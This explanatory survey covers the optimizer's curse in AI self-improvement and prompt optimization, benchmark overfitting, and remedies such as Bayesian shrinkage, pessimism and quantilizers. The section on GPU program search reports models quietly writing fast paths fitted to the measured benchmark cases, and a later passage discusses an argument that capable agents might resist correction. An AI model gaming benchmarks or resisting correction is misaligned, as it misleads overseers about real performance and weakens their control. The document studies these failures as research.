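An AI system that repeatedly rewrites itself and keeps the version with the best test score usually reports more progress than it has made. The overestimate can be larger than the real gain when the test has 16 items, but it is usually small when there are thousands, even after hundreds of attempts. A larger set doesn't help, though, if the system adapts to a feature that all the test items share and real cases don't.

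### A model that rewrites its own instructions

Many AI systems improve themselves by editing their own prompts, tools or code. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a simple version in which a small Qwen language model rewrites its own instructions. It starts with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." Each generation works as follows:

1. The model reads its current instruction and four of its mistakes.
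2. It writes four new versions.
3. The researchers score each version on a *selection set* of 16, 64 or 256 items.
4. If the best new version scores higher than the current one, it takes its place.

The loop uses the same selection set for all 20 generations. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 items held out from selection.

Hu and Tang wrote down their design and hypotheses before the main runs. They ran the loop eight times in each setting. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives averages in percentage points. The overestimate is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

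| Task and model size | True gain, 16 items | Overestimate, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Overestimate, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The larger evaluation set brought the scores much closer to true accuracy in every setting, but it led to clearly better instructions only on TREC. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly.

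### Why the loop accepts harmful changes

In separate runs, Hu and Tang tested every rewrite on held-out items. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 10 points and changes whether the answer is right on 17% of items. With 16 items, the measured change has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the rewrite looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain averages about 5 points, which is about 15 points above the true change. With 256 items, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, and the rewrite looks like an improvement only about once in 30,000 tries.

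Choosing the best of four rewrites adds to the problem. When the selection set had 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead over the average rewrite was real, depending on the setting. Across all settings and selection set sizes, the formula for regressional Goodhart predicted this share to within about 6 percentage points on average.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most rewrites are harmful, it seems sensible to demand more than a slightly higher score. Suppose the true effects of rewrites have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation e. If all of these are normally distributed, the Bayesian rule that gives the best expected result for a single generation accepts the top rewrite only if:

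measured gain > −μ × e²/s²

If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and s is also 5 points, the threshold is 20 points when e is 10 points and 1.25 points when e is 2.5 points.

Hu and Tang tested a version of this rule that estimated μ and s from earlier runs. For single decisions on 16 fresh items, it raised accuracy by 0.77 points per decision compared with accepting any change that scored higher, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. About half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

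The advantage disappeared over whole runs that reused the selection set. The Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance, averaged over 32 pairs of runs. Choosing a rewrite on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below simple acceptance. Both differences could be due to chance. A standard significance test did worse on TREC, where it missed 7 to 12 points of real gain because, with 16 items, it hardly ever accepted a rewrite.

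### The lock-in hypothesis

Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the selection set may already make simple acceptance cautious, an effect they call *lock-in*. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 50% but gets 10 of the 16 selection items right by luck. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 56% would get 9 right on average, so the loop would usually reject it. The current instruction keeps its lucky score as long as the items stay the same, so every later rewrite has to beat that score.

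Some of the results fit this explanation. With 16 items, the loop overestimated the gain by an average of 5.2 points when it replaced an instruction it had previously selected. Hu and Tang's model predicts 9.7 points for fresh items. In a test with 64 items and only three runs of each kind, drawing new items for each generation doubled the number of changes the loop accepted and reduced the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4.

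The cause is still unproved. Lock-in happens only if later rewrites don't share the current instruction's luck, but a rewrite often resembles the instruction it came from and may get the same lucky items right. It is also unclear whether lock-in blocks real progress. Late in the runs, 14% of rewrites scored up to 1.8 points better on the held-out items, and the loop accepted almost none of them. But 1.8 points is only one standard error, so these rewrites may not have been better.

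### Better starting points and prompt optimizers

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. They then tested two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA uses a prompt's failures on training tasks to rewrite it, then returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 generates a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

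| Method | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, competent start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
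| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

A larger set did not lead GEPA to better prompts, because scoring each prompt on more items leaves less of the budget for trying new prompts. With 256 items, GEPA found only about three candidates before the budget ran out. The gains reported here have a selection bias because they come from the same scores that the optimizers use to choose a prompt. GEPA's developers published results on separate test sets, which don't have this bias.

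### Reporting a result after the search

A developer can correct the reported gain by scoring the first and latest instructions on items that the loop never used for selection. With 64 such items, this takes 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop already uses. In Hu and Tang's runs, this correction removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is about as large as the average true gain, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

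*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes a more elaborate method called SIREN. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a set of items that the search did not use. SIREN makes ten random splits of these items, each into two halves. In each split, it uses one half to give higher-scoring candidates more weight and the other to measure the shortlist's weighted average accuracy. It then averages the results and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

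In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, reporting the top score overstated accuracy by 4.3 points. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

SIREN estimates the accuracy of a candidate picked at random, with higher-scoring candidates given more weight, while most developers deploy the top-scoring one. In the main experiments on real models, a candidate that scored 10 points higher got only about 11% more weight, so the estimate was close to a plain average of the shortlist. The top score was up to 3.1 points higher than this estimate on average, but some of that difference was the best candidate's real advantage.

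Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare each method with its own target. The average errors were then almost equal, at 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN. But this comparison treats the observed scores as the true ones, so it can't detect luck in them. A developer who plans to deploy one version would learn more by testing that version on fresh items.

### Programs that recognize the benchmark

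More items reduce the effect of luck, but a system can also adapt to a feature that all the items share. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models speed up programs for graphics chips. In each round, a model proposed a new version, which the search kept if it gave correct results and ran faster in a few measured settings. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program in a setting the search had not measured.

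In one task, programs had to handle polynomials of any degree, but every measured case had degree 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2 and described it as "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured cases, but it was 10% slower than the original on the held-out case, which had degree 3. Measuring more cases of degree 2 would not have revealed the slowdown.

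Of the 53 programs that were at least 5% faster in the measured settings, 16 did not keep their gain in the held-out one. In nine of these, the model had tuned the program to the measured settings, usually by adding a branch like the one for degree 2. Two gave wrong results in the held-out setting, and three used a strategy that suited only the measured data. In the other two, the hardware left no room for improvement. The models had not been prompted to exploit the benchmark.

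In three tasks, the task description mentioned the held-out setting, which compromised the held-out test. Some models passed by writing a branch specifically for that setting. When Gallego removed the mention and repeated the searches, the four branches that depended on it disappeared. One program's speed in the held-out setting fell from 2.3 times the original's to 0.7 times. Hiding the setting is not always enough, since a model can guess a standard value from public knowledge.

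All the tests used one type of chip, and most pairs of task and model had only one search, so the 30% failure rate is a rough estimate.

### Why heavily reused benchmarks have held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2019. Rebecca Roelofs and coauthors compared the public rankings that participants saw in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle with the final rankings on separate data, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Benjamin Recht and coauthors built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over.

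Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because successful strategies are easy to describe. They tested the idea with AI research agents on eight machine-learning tasks, most with 5,000 to 50,000 validation cases. One agent tried up to several hundred models and saw a validation score for each. A second agent summarized the best strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A third agent tried to reproduce the result using only this prompt and the training data.

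The second agent came within 5% of the record at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new one. Without any prompt, it only matched the first agent's first attempt. In a language-modelling task, the strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not when compressed to 8.

Bertran and colleagues also repeated the searches with less feedback, telling the agent only whether each model beat the previous best. The results on held-out data were as good as before or slightly better on all eight tasks.

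### Why a short description limits overfitting

If a prompt is the only route by which validation data can influence a model, the number of possible prompts limits the number of possible models. The counting argument behind the Ladder then applies. With M possible descriptions and n validation cases, the error is at most this, with 95% confidence:

√(ln(2M/0.05)/(2n))

If a strategy amounts to 30 yes-or-no choices, there are about a billion possible descriptions, and the error is at most 5 percentage points with 5,000 cases. With 16 cases, the limit is 87 points, which is nearly useless. The instructions in Hu and Tang's loops were also short, at no more than 180 words, but that could not make results on such a small set reliable.

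The bound for real prompts is much looser, because it has to allow for every possible string of tokens. It also applies only to the model that the third agent built from the prompt. The original model could still be overfitted, though a successful reproduction is evidence that it isn't.

The argument fails if the agent can access the validation data in another way. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents the validation cases and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 record points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Agents working from 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and they also failed on 6 of the other 64. The argument would also fail if a language model had memorized the validation data before the experiment.

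Compression also can't detect a shortcut that is short. A rule such as "use a fast path for degree 2" fits into 32 tokens, and a second agent could use it to reproduce the benchmark score. The bound applies only to new cases from the same source as the validation data, so it gives no protection when the real cases differ.

### Set size, rounds and feedback

The size of the selection set matters most in these experiments. In Hu and Tang's main runs, the overestimate also grew over the generations, but more slowly as the run went on. The table shows how much it had increased since the start, in percentage points:

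| Selection items | Generations 1–3 | Generations 4–10 | Generations 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The worst-case bound is much larger. The loop accepts one of four rewrites or none, so each generation has five possible outcomes, and twenty generations have at most 5²⁰ possible histories. For that many histories, the formula above allows an error of up to 26 points with 256 items and 6 points with 5,000.

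The size of the available improvements matters too. Bertran and colleagues think their agents often chose between very different strategies, with effects large enough to show up in a simple yes-or-no comparison. In Hu and Tang's loops, most real differences after the first few rewrites were small or negative, so luck had more influence on the choice.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used the prompt optimizer GEPA to improve how an agent cites its sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's score rose by 0.20 on 24 validation tasks but by only 0.08 on 500 held-out tasks about other topics. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorized answers, but these did not raise the score even on the training questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to selecting the prompt using few tasks and noisy scores.

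A further experiment varied the feedback given to GEPA, with two runs for each version. When GEPA received separate comments on each aspect of a citation, the improvement carried over to new topics. When it received only an overall score, the final prompts did worse on new topics than the original prompt.

GEPA's comments describe failures on training tasks, and the agents in Bertran and colleagues' study could also examine their training data freely, so GEPA's use of comments need not conflict with the success of yes-or-no feedback in that study. Detail about the training data can show a system what to fix, but detail about the selection set makes it easier to fit that set.

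Gallego's search gave the models exact speeds on the same settings it used to select programs, and a typical task had three settings. By Gallego's version of the worst-case bound, guaranteeing a score to within a tenth of its range after ten rounds would take about 530 settings if each round revealed only whether the new program was better, and about 67,000 with the feedback the models received.

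## Can an agent correct for its own selection?

An agent can correct for its own selection if it knows enough about its errors. It can shrink high estimates towards the value of a typical candidate, which requires a good guess about how candidates vary. It can choose by a lower bound on each candidate's value, but the bounds have to hold for every candidate. It can also limit its search, which requires a trusted source of actions. An agent that invents new actions may meet none of these requirements. A method from 2025 instead looks for improvements that a later test is likely to confirm.

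### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's correction uses Bayes' rule. The agent combines a prior distribution for the candidates' true values with the estimates, then chooses the candidate with the highest *posterior mean*, its average true value given those estimates. Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* presents this as the solution to the curse.

Suppose true values μ are normal with mean m and variance s², and each estimate V adds an independent normal error with variance e². Given V, the probability density of μ is proportional to:

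exp(−(μ − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2e²)

This is another normal curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, is where (μ − m)/s² = (V − μ)/e². Solving for μ gives:

posterior mean = m + s²/(s² + e²) × (V − m)

The agent therefore keeps only a share of the amount by which the estimate exceeds the prior mean, the same share as in the formula for regressional Goodhart. When s = e, the share is one half, which is why halving every estimate made the predictor perfectly calibrated in the earlier example.

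If the prior and the error model are right, an agent that uses posterior means as its predictions has zero expected disappointment for any number of candidates. Its choice depends only on the estimates, so given those estimates, the chosen candidate's true value is on average equal to its posterior mean. The shrunken estimates are therefore calibrated, whereas the original ones are only unbiased.

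### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every candidate has the same prior and the same size of error, shrinkage doesn't change their order. A comment on Muehlhauser's post gives an example where the errors differ. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labeled with its number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The dice for the first box are one-sided, so its label of 50 is exact. The dice for the other nine are 20-sided, and those boxes are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

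The difference between two 20-sided dice has a standard deviation of about 8.2. Suppose the agent's prior is that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. It then keeps 27% of a label's excess over 45, so it should expect the box labelled 60 to hold about 49 coins, which makes the box with exactly 50 the better choice. All nine uncertain boxes actually held 45.

If the prior standard deviation were 8 instead of 5, the estimate for the box labelled 60 would shrink only to about 52, and the agent would take that box.

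### Where does the prior come from?

Several commenters on the post objected that it is unclear which prior to use. One argued that the correction only replaces one set of estimates with another that may be just as flawed. The objection is strongest for new kinds of action, because the agent has no record of how similar actions turned out.

A wrong prior also causes larger errors as the agent compares more candidates. Suppose s and e are both 1 but the agent believes s is 2. It keeps 80% of each estimate when it should keep 50%, so it overestimates its choice by 0.44 with four candidates and by 1.37 with 1,000. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) similarly finds that some bias remains when the assumed prior is wider than the true one.

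Smith and Winkler reply that an agent can learn part of the prior from the estimates themselves. In their *hierarchical* model, the prior mean is also uncertain, so the agent shrinks each estimate towards a mix of its initial guess and the average estimate. An agent can also estimate the prior's spread. The nine uncertain labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of this, which leaves 5 for real differences between boxes, or a standard deviation of 2.2. The box labelled 60 then shrinks to 49.4, so the agent still takes the exact box. But nine labels are far too few to estimate the spread well, and a standard deviation above 3.1 would reverse the choice.

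The shape of the prior also affects how much extreme estimates should shrink. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, drawn from a shared distribution. This makes the prior heavy-tailed, so extreme estimates shrink less. That helps if a few experiments really have huge effects, but if the predictor instead makes rare, huge errors, extreme estimates should shrink more.

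According to Gelman's 2026 post, *The optimizer's curse*, the 2007 paper on decision trees tested two remedies, hierarchical Bayes and the *parametric bootstrap*. In a simple version of the bootstrap, the analyst treats the estimates as the true values, simulates new estimates with fresh errors, and picks the highest each time. The analyst then subtracts the average overestimate in these simulations from the original highest estimate. This version needs no prior, but it corrects too little because the estimates are more spread out than the true values. For the three worthless candidates, it would subtract 0.60 on average, although the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

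An agent could also rely less on its prior by measuring more. One commenter suggests that the agent should scrutinize the options that look best, then penalize any remaining uncertainty when it makes its final choice. In practice, people often use rough discounts. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the original findings might not replicate.

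None of these replies fully covers an agent that creates candidates by searching its own predictor. Such a search produces designs because their estimates are high, so their errors no longer average zero. In the two-legged robot example, five steps of gradient ascent led to a predicted score of 3.5 and a true score of −1. Shrinking 3.5 towards a typical score of 1 could never give −1. Reusing data causes a related problem. Hu and Tang's Bayesian acceptance rule for self-improvement loops lost its advantage when the loops reused their selection sets.

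### Choosing by a lower bound

An agent that uses pessimism subtracts a margin of error from each estimate and picks the candidate with the highest result. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses this for *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from past records and can't try anything new.

Suppose a hospital has records for one drug that 100 patients took and for 100 other drugs, each taken by one patient. The common drug has a true value of 1, the others have a true value of 0, and individual outcomes vary around these values with a standard deviation of 1. The common drug's average outcome has a standard error of only 0.1, but the highest of the other 100 results will typically be about 2.5. An agent that picks the drug with the highest average outcome will almost always pick a worthless one.

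The agent can set each margin to 3.48 times the standard deviation of that drug's error, so that all 101 margins hold at once with 95% probability. The common drug's lower bound is then about 0.65, while the highest lower bound among the other drugs averages about −1. The agent now picks the common drug more than 99% of the time.

The loss from any choice is the sum of three parts:

value of the best − value of the chosen = (estimate of the chosen − value of the chosen) + (value of the best − estimate of the best) + (estimate of the best − estimate of the chosen)

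The first part causes the optimizer's curse. Jin and colleagues call it *spurious correlation*, because the choice and the error depend on the same data. The second part averages to zero if the estimates are unbiased, since the data don't affect which candidate is truly best. The third is never positive, because the agent picks the highest estimate.

If the agent replaces each estimate with a lower bound, and every bound holds, the first part of the loss can't be positive, because no candidate is worth less than its lower bound. The second part is at most twice the best candidate's margin, so the total loss is too, however badly the records cover the other candidates. In the drug example, this limit is 0.70. If the best drug were one that only a single patient took, the limit would be about 7, which is useless. Pessimism protects the agent from bad options with little data, but it can make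 the agent miss good ones.

The same idea works for a sequence of decisions. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates each action's reward plus the value of later steps, subtracts a margin, and keeps the action with the highest result. Jin and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most twice the expected sum of the margins along the best policy's path.

### The bounds have to hold everywhere

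The theorem requires every margin to hold at once, for every situation, action and step, so it isn't enough for each margin to be reliable individually. If each lower bound holds 95% of the time, about 50 of 1,000 worthless candidates will have lower bounds above zero, and the agent will pick one of them.

With normal errors of known size, the margin needed to cover many candidates at once grows slowly with their number. For 95% confidence, it rises from 2.0 standard deviations for one candidate to 5.5 for a million. Candidates with no data are a harder problem. By the impossibility theorem for conditional coverage, an agent that assumes nothing about the world can't have useful bounds at every input.

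Jin and colleagues' main guarantee assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features. They call it "assumption-free" because the records don't have to cover every action. Their margin is larger for combinations of features that are rare in the records. If the records contain 1,000 robots whose legs are both 1 unit long, then with the paper's settings, a robot with legs of 2 and 0.5 would get a margin about 34 times as large as theirs. This would make the search less likely to choose unequal legs. However, the true score in this example includes a squared term, so the linear assumption is false and the theorem doesn't guarantee the bound.

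Under their assumptions, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. In practice, it is hard to find margins that are both valid and small. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the remaining issue once pessimism has removed the spurious correlation. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews one improvement, which bases the margin on how much outcomes vary rather than on their largest possible range. If outcomes could range from 0 to 100 but usually differ by only 2 or 3, this makes the margin much smaller.

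### Pessimistic best-of-N

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to best-of-N with a learned penalty for unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using typical answers from the language model. The network should copy familiar answers well and unusual ones badly, so its error serves as the penalty:

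pessimistic score = reward model's score − λ × copying error

An earlier version by Huang and colleagues instead kept the distribution of chosen answers close to the source. Yu and colleagues say this method prevented accuracy from falling as N grew, but struggled to beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

They tested their method with a small Llama model and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the penalty network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at the best N and at N = 512.

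| Answers chosen by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but they compare their method's accuracy at its best N with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. At N = 512 for both, the improvement is 9.6 percentage points, or 13%.

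On the other two sets, the agent did better when it picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's poor accuracy on harder problems. Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one of their examples, the answer that the reward model ranked highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first.

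### When the penalty is learned

A score minus a learned penalty is itself a learned score. If the penalty is too small for some bad answers, searching over more answers makes finding them more likely. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with this combined score fell from 18.5% to 11.0% as the number of answers searched (N) grew.

A network that copies better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar answers. Yu and colleagues' larger penalty networks had about half the copying error of the smaller ones, but led to slightly lower accuracy at N = 512 (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also learned to copy unusual answers. The choice of what to copy matters more. When the network had to copy a random network's output instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%.

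The copying error measures how unfamiliar an answer is, and there is no guarantee that this error exceeds the reward model's error. Yu and colleagues' proof that their method improves on best-of-N covers only a simplified linear setting with strong assumptions. Conservative objective models and conservative cost critics also learn their pessimism, so Jin and colleagues' theorem applies to them only where their bounds hold.

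### Choosing at random from the top

A *quantilizer* is an agent that limits how hard it optimizes. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The agent needs a *base distribution* of actions that its developers trust, such as the actions a person would likely take. It ranks the actions by predicted value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. When q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always picking the action in the base distribution with the highest predicted value.

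Carey (2019) sets out the mathematics in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The agent takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so if harm is never negative, the agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. This is the likelihood-ratio bound again, and it holds even if the agent has no estimate of harm.

Suppose a company's employees write delivery plans whose profits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000. One plan in 100,000 causes a $10 million accident that the profit estimates leave out, so the average harm is $100 per plan. If the profit estimates are otherwise accurate, a quantilizer does as follows:

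| Fraction q | Average extra profit | Most expected harm | Worst-case net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| 0.2 | $1,400 | $500 | $900 |
| 0.1 | $1,750 | $1,000 | $750 |
| 0.01 | $2,670 | $10,000 | −$7,330 |
| 0.001 | $3,370 | $100,000 | −$96,630 |

In the worst case, all the harmful plans are among the most profitable ones, and the company should choose from roughly the top fifth. If harm is unrelated to profit, the expected harm stays at $100 whatever q is, but choosing from the top fifth would bring in only $1,400 extra on average, compared with about $4,860 from the best of a million plans.

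A quantilizer gets the highest predicted value possible under a given limit on the likelihood ratio. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and best-of-100 can both make an action up to 100 times as likely, but the quantilizer's average extra profit is $2,670, compared with $2,510 for best-of-100.

### Where quantilizers fail

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary plans already carry a serious risk, a tenfold increase may be unacceptable. If every plan with a high predicted value is harmful, choosing at random among them does not help.

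Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. A quantilizer that uses q = 0.1 at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of steps up to 10 billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. It could instead apply the limit once to the whole sequence, but then it could optimize each step much less. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey shows that hidden benefits are a problem too. Suppose 90% of actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and 10% have a hidden harm of 9. An agent that imitates the base distribution then has an average hidden effect of zero. But if the harmful actions have the highest predicted values, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks one and causes a harm of 9. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

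Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real goal. A hopping robot had to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. A car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In a pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human games.

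Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot was clearly better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

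A researcher commenting in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling many actions and picking one of the best is simple, but making a trained agent behave this way in everything it does is harder.

### Should there be a limit on optimization?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. They start from the fact that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model can't represent every function, the data are finite, and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want.

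Maier and colleagues then use the earlier results on Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a proxy harder can make the outcome worse if the proxy's error has a heavy enough tail. Nobody can write down the true goal exactly, so nobody can measure that tail or find in advance the point where more optimization starts to make the outcome worse. A highly capable agent might also resist correction, because staying in operation helps it pursue almost any objective. They conclude that developers should stop optimizing early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict how much the model can represent.

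They acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, and that more optimization remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. They call the case where more optimization does harm a "plausible default" and don't claim to have proved it. They also cite researchers who dispute that capable agents would tend to seek self-preservation and resources.

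The argument also doesn't show that strong optimization will be harmful, because a model with even a tiny training error doesn't fully satisfy its objective. And unless developers can locate the turning point, they can't tell whether a particular limit is safely below it. They can sometimes find it when they can measure true outcomes. Tian and colleagues, for example, used separate problems to decide when a planner should stop searching. The case for a general limit is therefore strongest where outcomes are hard to measure or a single failure would be irreversible.

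### Improvements that a later test can confirm

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) presents a method that considers both a new policy's predicted gain and its expected *z-score* in a later test. In that test, an analyst uses inverse probability weighting on held-out outcomes to check whether the new policy beats the old one. The z-score is the gain divided by the standard error of the analyst's estimate, and a value of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

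Suppose a trial gave a treatment to a random half of 200 people. It raises everyone's outcome by 0.6. Outcomes otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 for half the people and 10 for the other half. If the analyst measures outcomes from the midpoint between the treated and untreated averages, the two extreme policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Gain over the trial's random policy | Expected z-score | Chance of passing the test |
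|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.30 | 0.6 | 8% |
| Highest z-score | 0.15 | 3.0 | 84% |

The policy with the highest z-score treats everyone in the predictable half, but only 50.5% of the unpredictable half. This barely changes treatment for the unpredictable half, so their outcomes add little noise to the comparison. In general, the method shifts each person's chance of treatment from its old value in proportion to the predicted benefit divided by the variance of that estimate, stopping at 0 or 1. Bastani and colleagues derive the whole range of policies between the two extremes. Along this range, any further gain lowers the expected z-score.

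Collecting more data doesn't always solve the problem for the policy with the highest predicted gain. In one of the paper's examples, each new person's outcome is more variable than the last, and that policy's expected z-score stays below 1.42 however many people join. In simulations, the paper's method found improvements that passed the test where ordinary optimization failed.

The method still relies on predicted benefits and variances, and if these are wrong, the policy may bring no gain. The held-out outcomes then make a false claim of success unlikely, as long as the analyst did not use them to choose the policy.
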